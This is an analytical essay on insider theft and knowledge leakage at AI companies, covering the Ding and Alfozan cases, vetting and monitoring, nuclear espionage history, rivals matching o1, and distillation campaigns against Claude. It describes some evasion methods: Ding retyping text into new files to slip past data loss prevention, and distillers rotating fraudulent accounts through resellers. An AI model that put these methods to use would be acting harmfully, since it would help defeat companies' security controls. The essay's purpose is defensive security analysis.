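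Nobody knows what share of an AI company's staff is compromised. One in 1,000 is an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy. The National Research Council mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history and thinks the true rate of serious spies in American security agencies is far below 1 per cent. An AI company could be worse off, because it hires quickly and may be among the few most important targets for several states, or better off if only a few dozen people can reach the weights.

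The lessons about poor management seem to carry over to companies better than the lessons about vetting. Unlike companies, governments can prosecute people who reveal secrets, demand financial records and refuse a clearance. American law also prevents most private employers from screening staff with polygraph tests, though the FBI never gave Hanssen one either. But the agencies that employed Hanssen and Ames failed mostly at things that any employer can do. The CIA responded to Ames's lost briefcase with only a verbal reprimand and did not follow up his one counselling session about drinking. A company can read its own access logs, keep a record of security violations and tell a new manager what the last one knew.

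AI staff change employers often, which makes theft easier to disguise. Moving to a rival is normal for an AI researcher, whereas a CIA officer who did so would cause a crisis. AI researchers also have lawful reasons to talk to competitors, and they take everything they remember with them when they leave. A company that reviews departing staff will have many people to review, and may discourage applicants if it treats those who leave as suspects. Copying a file is also harder to detect than stealing uranium, because a nuclear site can weigh its uranium to find out whether some is missing, while the owner of a copied file still has the original.

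### Better data on insiders

Bunn and Sagan want nuclear operators to share reports of security incidents, as operators already do for accidents. AI companies could do the same through a trusted third party that removes the names. The reports would need to include how many people had the same access as the thief, how long he had worked there and who first noticed something wrong. Reports of recruitment attempts that employees rejected would be at least as useful, because they would show how often states and rivals approach AI staff. Companies rarely publish these attempts, and an employee who fears losing his job may not report one.

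Researchers also need comparison groups. For each known thief, they could choose several colleagues with a similar job and length of service, then look for the same warning signs in all their records without knowing which person was the thief. This would show how much more common each sign, such as large downloads at night, is among thieves than among their colleagues. To protect privacy, an outside team could examine the records and publish only totals.

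Random audits could set an upper bound on the share of insiders who are stealing. If auditors thoroughly examined 3,000 randomly chosen employees and found no thief, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was stealing. If their method would miss half of all thieves, they would need to examine about 6,000. Few AI companies have that many people with sensitive access, so several would have to pool their results. The audits would also miss employees whom a state had recruited but not yet used.

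The easiest number to measure is probably d in the formula for the two-person rule. A company could send approvers fake harmful requests, some of them apparently from senior managers, and count how many they approve. If they approved 20 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between 13 and 29 per cent. The approvers must not know when to expect the test. At Y-12, years before the protesters broke in, managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards earned "outstanding" ratings, and their employer received $2.2 million in bonuses.

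## Insider cases and defences at AI companies

Two criminal cases provide the most detailed public evidence about insiders at AI companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations at the company and is awaiting trial. Prosecutors have not accused either man of taking model weights.

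### How Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022. He copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those.

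The files described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Such documents would help someone build a training cluster, but they can't be used to run a model. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The material listed in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) includes specifications for version 6 of the TPU, which Google did not announce until May 2024.

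| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Began uploading files | Its systems logged transfers, but nobody noticed these |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become technology chief of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, for about $14,800 a month | Ding did not mention it |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | Ding did not mention Rongshu |
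| May 2023 | Stopped uploading; by the end of the month, had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan | Ding did not mention it |
| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing until 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files while in China | Detected this upload |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building | Badge records showed him at work |
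| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator that the files were evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them | Did not learn of the earlier uploads |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | Received his notice |
| 29 December 2023 | Had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January | Learned of the Beijing presentation, cut off his access, and found the earlier uploads and the badge scans |

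The main uploads went undiscovered for 19 months after the first one. Google's data loss prevention system monitored transfers out of the network, but copying the text into new files helped Ding evade it. Such systems often recognise a confidential file by its label or hash, and a new file containing the same text doesn't have the original's label or hash. Software that compares short passages of text could have matched the copies to the originals. The amount of data was also too small to attract attention. Ding uploaded a thousand files in just under a year, or about three a day. Prosecutors presented roughly 2,000 pages at trial, which would take up about six megabytes as plain text.

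Google also compared where an employee's badge was used with where he logged in, and raised an alarm if the two did not match. Scans of Ding's borrowed badge could have triggered the alarm if he was working openly from a Chinese address, but according to the indictment, investigators discovered the scans by watching video from the entrance.

Google's conduct in the three weeks after the first detection is harder to excuse than the earlier delay. By 8 December it knew that an employee with access to its chip designs had uploaded files from China to a personal account. It accepted his signed statement, and found the earlier uploads only when it searched his network history on 29 December. In the meantime, according to the evidence at trial, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that Google told reporters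 it had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

### The conviction and the sentence

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Trade-secret theft requires an intention to benefit somebody other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that his actions will benefit a foreign government. According to The Wire China, Ding's lawyers had told the jury that, like many Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, he was looking to start a company while still employed at a large one.

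On 20 August 2026 federal judge Vince Chhabria overturned part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Much of the indictment's evidence of government links dates from November and December 2023, when the main uploads had been over for half a year. In those months Ding cited Chinese national policy to investors and applied to a state talent programme.

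The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, against a standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Together these come to less than 15 months' pay at the salary Rongshu offered him, so the financial penalties alone would not deter many people.

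Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port about two days earlier. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that cameras had filmed the arrested man, Alfozan, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. He had worked for OpenAI as an engineer since July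 2025.

Prosecutors allege that he used AI to prepare. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the criminal complaint says he used a "productivity tool" to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. Later court filings identify the tool as OpenAI's Codex, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report. In those filings, prosecutors say he repeatedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and that he also wanted internal background, such as Slack messages, on a visit by ministry officials.

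The complaint also cites questions about building and hiding a recorder, asked from a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's spouse. Some of the questions included the recorder's MAC address, a number that identifies a device on a network, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). On 5 October, Alfozan entered the conference room and looked behind the television, according to the complaint. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder.

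The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI dismissed him. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October for intercepting oral communications. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that he is not charged with trade secret theft or espionage. World Journal's Chinese-language report *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* says that the indictment covers the period from about 28 September to 5 October and that the maximum sentence is five years.

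On 23 November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September. He had allegedly sorted them by date, made transcripts with AI and uploaded some to Dropbox. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that they also found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. OpenAI found the device behind the television within about two days, but if the dates of the recordings are right, somebody had been recording its meetings for weeks by then.

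Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, said the allegations were out of character, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). The defence has since told the court that Alfozan has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. It portrays him as an overcurious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Prosecutors respond that he was often in contact with people linked to the Saudi government while making the recordings.

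In mid-November the prosecution said it was not aware of any evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On 24 November, however, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The judge, Alex Tse, still ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Tse remarked that the case was not, at that point, a "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

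OpenAI said it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the files but offers little reassurance about ideas, because people in that room often discussed unpublished research and technical progress. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours. At a kilobyte of text per minute, their transcripts would fill nearly ten megabytes, and Dean assumed that one kilobyte of recent secrets could do serious damage. However, most of the recordings may be of no interest to a rival, since only dozens of the 540 files on one device captured meetings at OpenAI.

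### Engineers who leave for a competitor

Companies have also filed civil suits over employees who changed jobs. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not describe misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. Apple and OpenAI have also been in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files to their new jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

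These suits show what companies suspect, which may differ from what happened, and a company may sue partly to discourage other employees from leaving. They also show how difficult it is to prove that a new employer used a secret. A download log can show that an employee took a file, but proving that the file influenced a competitor's model requires evidence from inside the competitor.

A court can order someone to return files or keep them off certain projects for a while, but they will still remember what they learned. California, where most of these companies have their main offices, also does not enforce agreements that forbid employees from working for a competitor.

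### Checks on people

Ding and Alfozan would probably both have passed a background check at hiring. Ding had worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google, and his first known upload came three years after he joined. Alfozan had studied at MIT and had been an intern at Microsoft. Such checks are more useful against applicants who use false identities. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had helped North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 companies under stolen names. Meeting applicants in person and examining their documents would defeat much of that scheme.

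The draft SL5 standard has a vetting scheme with five tiers, so a company can examine some employees more closely than others. The scheme's value depends on how the company assigns people to tiers. A company that considered only access to weights would have put Ding in a low tier, because he worked with infrastructure. Alfozan's tier would have mattered less, because he allegedly obtained information that his job did not give him access to.

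Repeated checks on outside work might have exposed Ding. His contract forbade conflicting jobs, but Google relied on him to report them. By May 2023 he was running a company, and he presented it at an investor conference that November. A yearly search of company registers and conference programmes could have revealed this before he resigned. Common names would produce many false matches, which the employer would have to check without treating them as accusations.

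Security training mostly covers threats from outsiders. According to Mint, OpenAI warns its staff about strangers who befriend them at a playground, eavesdrop in cafes or offer sex. It tells them not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaning staff are working for somebody else. None of this would stop an employee who has decided to steal, and Ding had to take Google's security training. Training might help a thief's colleagues, but Google trained all its staff and one of them still scanned Ding's badge for him. According to Mint, this was an intern, who may have found it hard to refuse a senior engineer. A rule against using another person's badge, with an easy way to report such requests, would probably help more than another general warning.

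### Limits on access and copying

Stricter compartmentalisation would have reduced what Ding could take. Google already restricted the stolen material to employees whose work related to it, but that group was broad. Ding's job was to make GPUs run efficiently, yet two of the four items in the original indictment were specifications for TPUs. If he did not need those for his work, narrower permissions would have kept them from him. But narrower permissions can also make work harder, because engineers who design one part of a data centre often need to know how the other parts work.

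Executive meetings bring together information from projects that are otherwise kept in separate compartments, so Alfozan apparently did not need access to any of the projects' files. AI assistants can also weaken compartments if they search calendars and messages that the user could not open. The draft SL5 standard treats AI systems as a kind of insider, so it would make sense to limit each answer to what the user is allowed to read. A company could also set an alert for employees who repeatedly ask an assistant about executive meetings they aren't invited to. If the allegations about Codex are true, such an alert might have identified Alfozan before anyone found a recorder.

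The draft requires two people to approve operations on weights. Google could not practically require a second person's approval every time an engineer opened a design document, but it could require it for transfers to addresses outside the company. Ding would then have had to persuade a colleague to approve his uploads or find another way to copy the files, such as photographing them. A two-person rule for uploads therefore works best together with the draft's ban on cameras.

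Monitoring came closest to stopping Ding, since Google already had the evidence in its logs and found it once somebody had a reason to look. The difficulty is the amount of activity to review. If 2,000 engineers each sent one harmless file a month to a personal account, analysts would have about 95 files to check every working day. They could start with people who have access to chip designs and are in a country where the company already restricts network access.

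CERT recommends reviewing the previous 30 days of an employee's activity when they resign. That would have missed the main theft, because Ding stopped those uploads almost eight months before he gave notice. A two-year review would have found them, but it would involve much more data about people who had done nothing wrong.

### Controls in the office

The draft's ban on wireless equipment in Red Zones works only if someone enforces it, and a thumb-sized recorder is easy to carry past a guard who does not search people. A conference room lock that opened only for people invited to the meeting would have been a simpler obstacle, since Alfozan was apparently able to enter the room on 5 October. Removing the television's USB power would have forced whoever planted the device to use a battery.

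Regular searches of the room limit how long a planted device can record. With weekly searches, a device planted at a random time would record for three and a half days on average. According to Antena 3, OpenAI found this device during a routine check, which is some evidence that searches work. But if Alfozan recorded earlier meetings with a device he carried in and out, searches of an empty room would not have found it.

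OpenAI says it used AI to identify him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), but it has not explained how. The chatbot questions included the recorder's MAC address, so anyone able to search them could have connected the account to the device. This success may not be easy to repeat, because somebody who builds a recorder without asking a chatbot leaves no such record.

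### Suspicion of foreign-born employees

Ding is a Chinese citizen and Alfozan is a Saudi citizen. Both had studied in the United States and become permanent residents. American officials have called technology companies' employment of Chinese nationals a weakness, and Mint reports that some allege such employees share secrets with Beijing. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's best AI talent comes from China. A company that pushed these people out would lose some of the researchers whose ideas it wants to protect, and some might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

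The concern has some basis, because a government can threaten an employee's relatives who live under its control, or offer him a job and money for a company at home. But nationality is a poor guide to whom a government will recruit. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. He was an American citizen, so a check limited to Saudi employees would have missed him. It would have covered his Saudi colleague Ali Alzabarah, whom prosecutors also charged but who had left the country.

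Suppose a company has 3,000 American-born employees, of whom one in 1,000 is stealing, and 2,000 foreign-born employees, of whom two in 1,000 are. If the company watches only the foreign-born employees, it misses three of the seven thieves and puts 1,996 innocent people under suspicion. These rates are invented, and assuming that foreign-born employees are twice as likely to steal strengthens the case for watching them. Nobody has published the real rates.

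Pernik has complained that Alfozan's birthplace attracted more attention than any other fact in the case. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he told The National. Investigators may still reasonably ask about contacts with a foreign government if they would ask everyone the same questions. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known in circles that connect Silicon Valley with the kingdom, according to Antena 3, so he had innocent reasons to know Saudi officials. If all employees had to report such contacts, a company could distinguish open contacts from hidden ones. The rule would also have to protect people who report, because a Chinese-born researcher who expects to lose access for mentioning an approach from Beijing has good reason to keep quiet.

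### What companies would have to disclose

Randy Watt, who heads a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but the article gives no figures to support this, and his firm benefits when companies worry about insiders. AI companies could publish a few numbers that would replace such guesses without helping a thief.

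For each confirmed insider case, a company could publish the time between the first theft and its discovery, and say whether monitoring, a colleague or chance revealed it. Ding's main uploads were discovered 19 months after they began, through news of an investor conference. Once Alfozan's trial is over, OpenAI could say when and how the first recording was made, and how many innocent employees its AI investigation considered.

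Staged thefts would show more about a company's defences than real cases, which are rare. Without warning the security team, testers with ordinary accounts could copy dummy documents by Ding's method and leave harmless recorders in meeting rooms. If the team detected all of 20 such attempts, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 86 per cent of attempts of that kind. Outsiders would need to choose the methods, because a company that tests itself only against methods used in past thefts will soon do well on the tests, even if it would miss new methods.

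Companies could also report how many people can read each class of secret, how many alerts led to an investigation, and how many of the people investigated had done nothing wrong. They should give the last figure separately for American-born and foreign-born staff, with the size of each group. If a company investigated innocent foreign-born employees five times as often as innocent American-born ones in similar jobs, it would have to explain why.

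## Whether ideas can be kept once rivals can reconstruct them

An engineer who leaves a company without copying any files still knows what worked there. A rival may not need to hire that engineer, because its own researchers might find the same method within months. How long a company can keep an idea to itself therefore depends on both the company's security and how hard the idea is to rediscover.

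### Why ideas leak

A limit on outbound data does not protect a secret that fits in one sentence. Many people may know such a secret, perhaps 1,000 at a leading company if Dean's assumption is right. Some of them will move to competitors, and many have friends there. Rivals also learn from each product the company releases that a problem has a solution, and can then assign more people to it.

Suppose 100 people know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The table gives the results for other numbers.

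| People who know | Chance that each leaks it in a year | Secret survives one year | Secret survives two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 74% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 14% |

Telling a tenth as many people helps about as much as making each person ten times less likely to talk, and is probably easier. Nobody has measured the 1 per cent figure. The calculation also treats every leak as complete, although an employee may pass on only part of an idea or tell only one of several rivals.

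Secrecy is useful only until rivals find the method themselves. If a method would otherwise leak in three months, perfect secrecy protects it for six more months if rivals would take nine to rediscover it, but adds nothing if they would take two. Rediscovery comes sooner when more rivals are looking. A single rival with a 10 per cent chance of finding the method each month takes ten months on average, but with five such rivals, the first finds it after about two and a half.

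Six months matters because a company that keeps making discoveries gains that time on each of them. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a factor of about three a year, rivals three months behind in methods need 1.3 times as much computing as the company to reach a given result. Rivals nine months behind need 2.4 times as much.

### What the atomic spies gave the Soviet Union

The best-documented theft of scientific ideas happened at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he decided to spy, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) attributes Fuchs's spying to communist conviction and, with less confidence, Hall's to ideology mixed with ego. Los Alamos security officers listened to telephone calls and read the staff's mail but caught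 no spies there.

According to Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, the spies gave the Soviet Union a reasonably complete understanding of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues where this knowledge came from. Instead, he proposed the stolen ideas at meetings and seminars as promising lines of research, and Soviet physicists then investigated them independently, according to a summary of David Holloway's history by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin ordered a crash programme after the bombing of Hiroshima, and Kurchatov chose to follow the American route, according to The New York Review of Books.

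Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave this range for Fuchs alone in an interview reported in November 1950 under the headline *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can calculate the figure, because the Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated all the work. Most of the effort also went into producing plutonium and enriched uranium, where the Soviets had to solve most of the problems themselves.

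The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. If espionage saved the Soviets two years, perfect secrecy would have extended the American lead from four years to six. That is a large gain, but the monopoly would still have been short.

In the late 1940s, some scientists who opposed stricter secrecy argued that the bomb's only important secret was that it worked, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Wellerstein contrasts this with the view of generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the American project. They believed that a rival starting from scratch would need years to acquire the industrial know-how, and they wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive to copy. Wellerstein thinks both positions have some merit. An AI company that adopts the generals' aim can consider a secret well kept if keeping it delayed rivals or raised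 their costs, even if everyone eventually learns it.

The comparison may understate the value of stolen ideas in AI. A Soviet physicist who knew the right design still had to wait for reactors and factories. A rival AI company may already own the chips it needs to use a better training method in its next run.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to test whether a country could design a bomb without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records. Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

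The physicists could read anything public and ask for computer calculations, but they had to avoid classified material. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. Livermore had planned for one year, but the work took about three years part-time, or three person-years in all. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of their design for a plutonium bomb. They had chosen the plutonium design over a simpler uranium one partly because it was a more interesting problem.

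James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, told them afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, does not accept this as proof. The laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' predictions, and its reviewers thought the physicists were overconfident about the size of the explosion. Government censors removed most of the evaluation before releasing it. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

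Some records published since then support Frank. He told officials at classified briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. But Frank was speaking for the laboratory that organised the experiment, and the calculations that could settle the matter are still secret.

Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and did not think that just any three physicists could have done the same. AI companies have far more than three people of that ability, and when a competitor releases a product, they also know that it can be built.

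The experiment covered only the design. Livermore estimated that a country would also need to spend about $60 million on plants to make the plutonium and about $10 million a year to run them.

### Skills that do not travel on paper

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that much of what a bomb designer knows is tacit, held in people's skills and not in equations or drawings. They thought that if all the designers retired without training successors, anyone who wanted to build new weapons would partly have to reinvent them. They wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner had advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up employing several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

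Frank similarly said, when he presented the Nth Country Experiment, that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. On this view, a thief who copies a document gets less than its owner fears, and Fuchs was valuable partly because he understood what he passed on.

Training a large AI model also takes tacit skill. An experienced researcher can tell from a graph that a run is about to fail, or guess which results from a small model will hold for a large one. But AI researchers can learn by trial and error much faster than bomb designers could, because they can try a change on a small model within hours, while bomb designers had to wait for a nuclear test. A thief also needs less skill to use stolen code than a stolen blueprint. He can run a working training program on similar machines without understanding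 every line, but with a blueprint he still has to learn to make the parts.

Tacit skill is also the easiest thing to move lawfully, because a rival can hire the person who has it.

### How soon rivals matched o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company said o1's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think, but it did not publish the method or show users the model's full reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated a similar model in November, and Google did so in December. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model. According to DeepSeek's paper, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for the finished version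 of o1.

The paper revealed much of what OpenAI had kept secret, or at least a method that worked about as well. DeepSeek's researchers began with an ordinary language model and gave it mathematics and programming problems that a computer could mark, rewarding correct answers in the right format. An experimental version that had seen no worked examples of reasoning improved from 15.6 to 71 per cent on the same competition. For R1 itself, they first trained the model on a few thousand examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on about 800,000 examples. They also described failed attempts to reward individual reasoning steps and to use a search method borrowed from game-playing programs. They did not release their training data or training code.

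The main idea was simple, and OpenAI had already announced that it worked. This is good evidence that a product launch can give away most of a secret. But the four months between o1's release and R1 leave out the time OpenAI had the method before the release. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve some mathematical problems. If that project led to o1, as later reports suggested, OpenAI kept the method to itself for at least 14 months before R1 appeared.

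### What the open-model lag measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has estimated how long the best open models, whose weights can be downloaded, take to catch up with the best closed ones. It compares models using a single score that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

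This is a lenient way to count, because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of repeated estimates, which allow for uncertainty in the scores. When the researchers required it to have a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored when it came out five months earlier. On average the open models were 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

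Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, puts the range since R1 at roughly three to seven months, but cautions that the tests use simple set-ups, which differ from the tools that developers train their models to use. Epoch AI believes its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best models.

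None of these figures measures how long a secret lasts. A rival could know every method and still be six months behind because it has fewer chips. Another might lack several methods but make up for them with more computing power.

The lag also does not show how the followers caught up. They may have rediscovered the methods, read about them, hired someone who knew them, stolen them or trained on the outputs of the leader's models. Suppose the lag is four months. If rivals needed four months to work everything out alone, better security would not have lengthened the lead. If they would have needed twelve months alone and copying saved them eight, perfect security would have tripled it. These cases call for opposite policies, but no one can tell them apart from the lag alone.

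### Distillation

Distillation bypasses all of a company's internal security. A distiller asks the model questions as a customer would and trains another model on the answers, which requires no insider and no access to the company's building or network. Because the company sells these answers, it can't withhold them from a distiller without knowing who the distiller is.

The distiller gets some of the model's abilities without its weights or code, but does not learn how the company trained it. A student trained only to imitate its teacher will usually stay behind it, and the distiller has to repeat the process when the teacher improves. The student can go further if the teacher writes problems or grades answers for reinforcement learning, because the student then learns from its own attempts.

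In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges, more than | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
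| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis and vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which need not look unusual for a programmer. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because they sent tens of thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

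DeepSeek's share is under 1 per cent of the total, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and such reasoning makes good training data. R1's further training used about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could matter.

The US government made the accusation official in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, released a memo about industrial-scale distillation by foreign actors. He said the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails.

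In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies allegedly targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies list which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

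China's foreign ministry called the April accusation "slander", according to 4o4 AI, a news site summarising an Ars Technica report. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation by OpenAI in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but accepted that the web pages it had collected contained text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek gave this answer before Anthropic made its charges.

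The accusations are specific and come from several organisations, so large-scale distillation very probably took place, but how much it contributed to the Chinese companies' progress is much less clear. Anthropic says that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Request logs record what a company asked for, but not how much its model improved. Showing that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy would require evidence from inside them, or an experiment that trained the same model with and without the American models' answers.

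Distillation itself is a normal technique, and Anthropic notes that frontier companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) treats Anthropic's complaint as part of a long-running debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plans will worry Chinese companies much.

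Anthropic is trying to detect suspicious patterns, check customers' identities more strictly and share information with other companies. It is also developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because a clear explanation that helps a customer also helps train another model.

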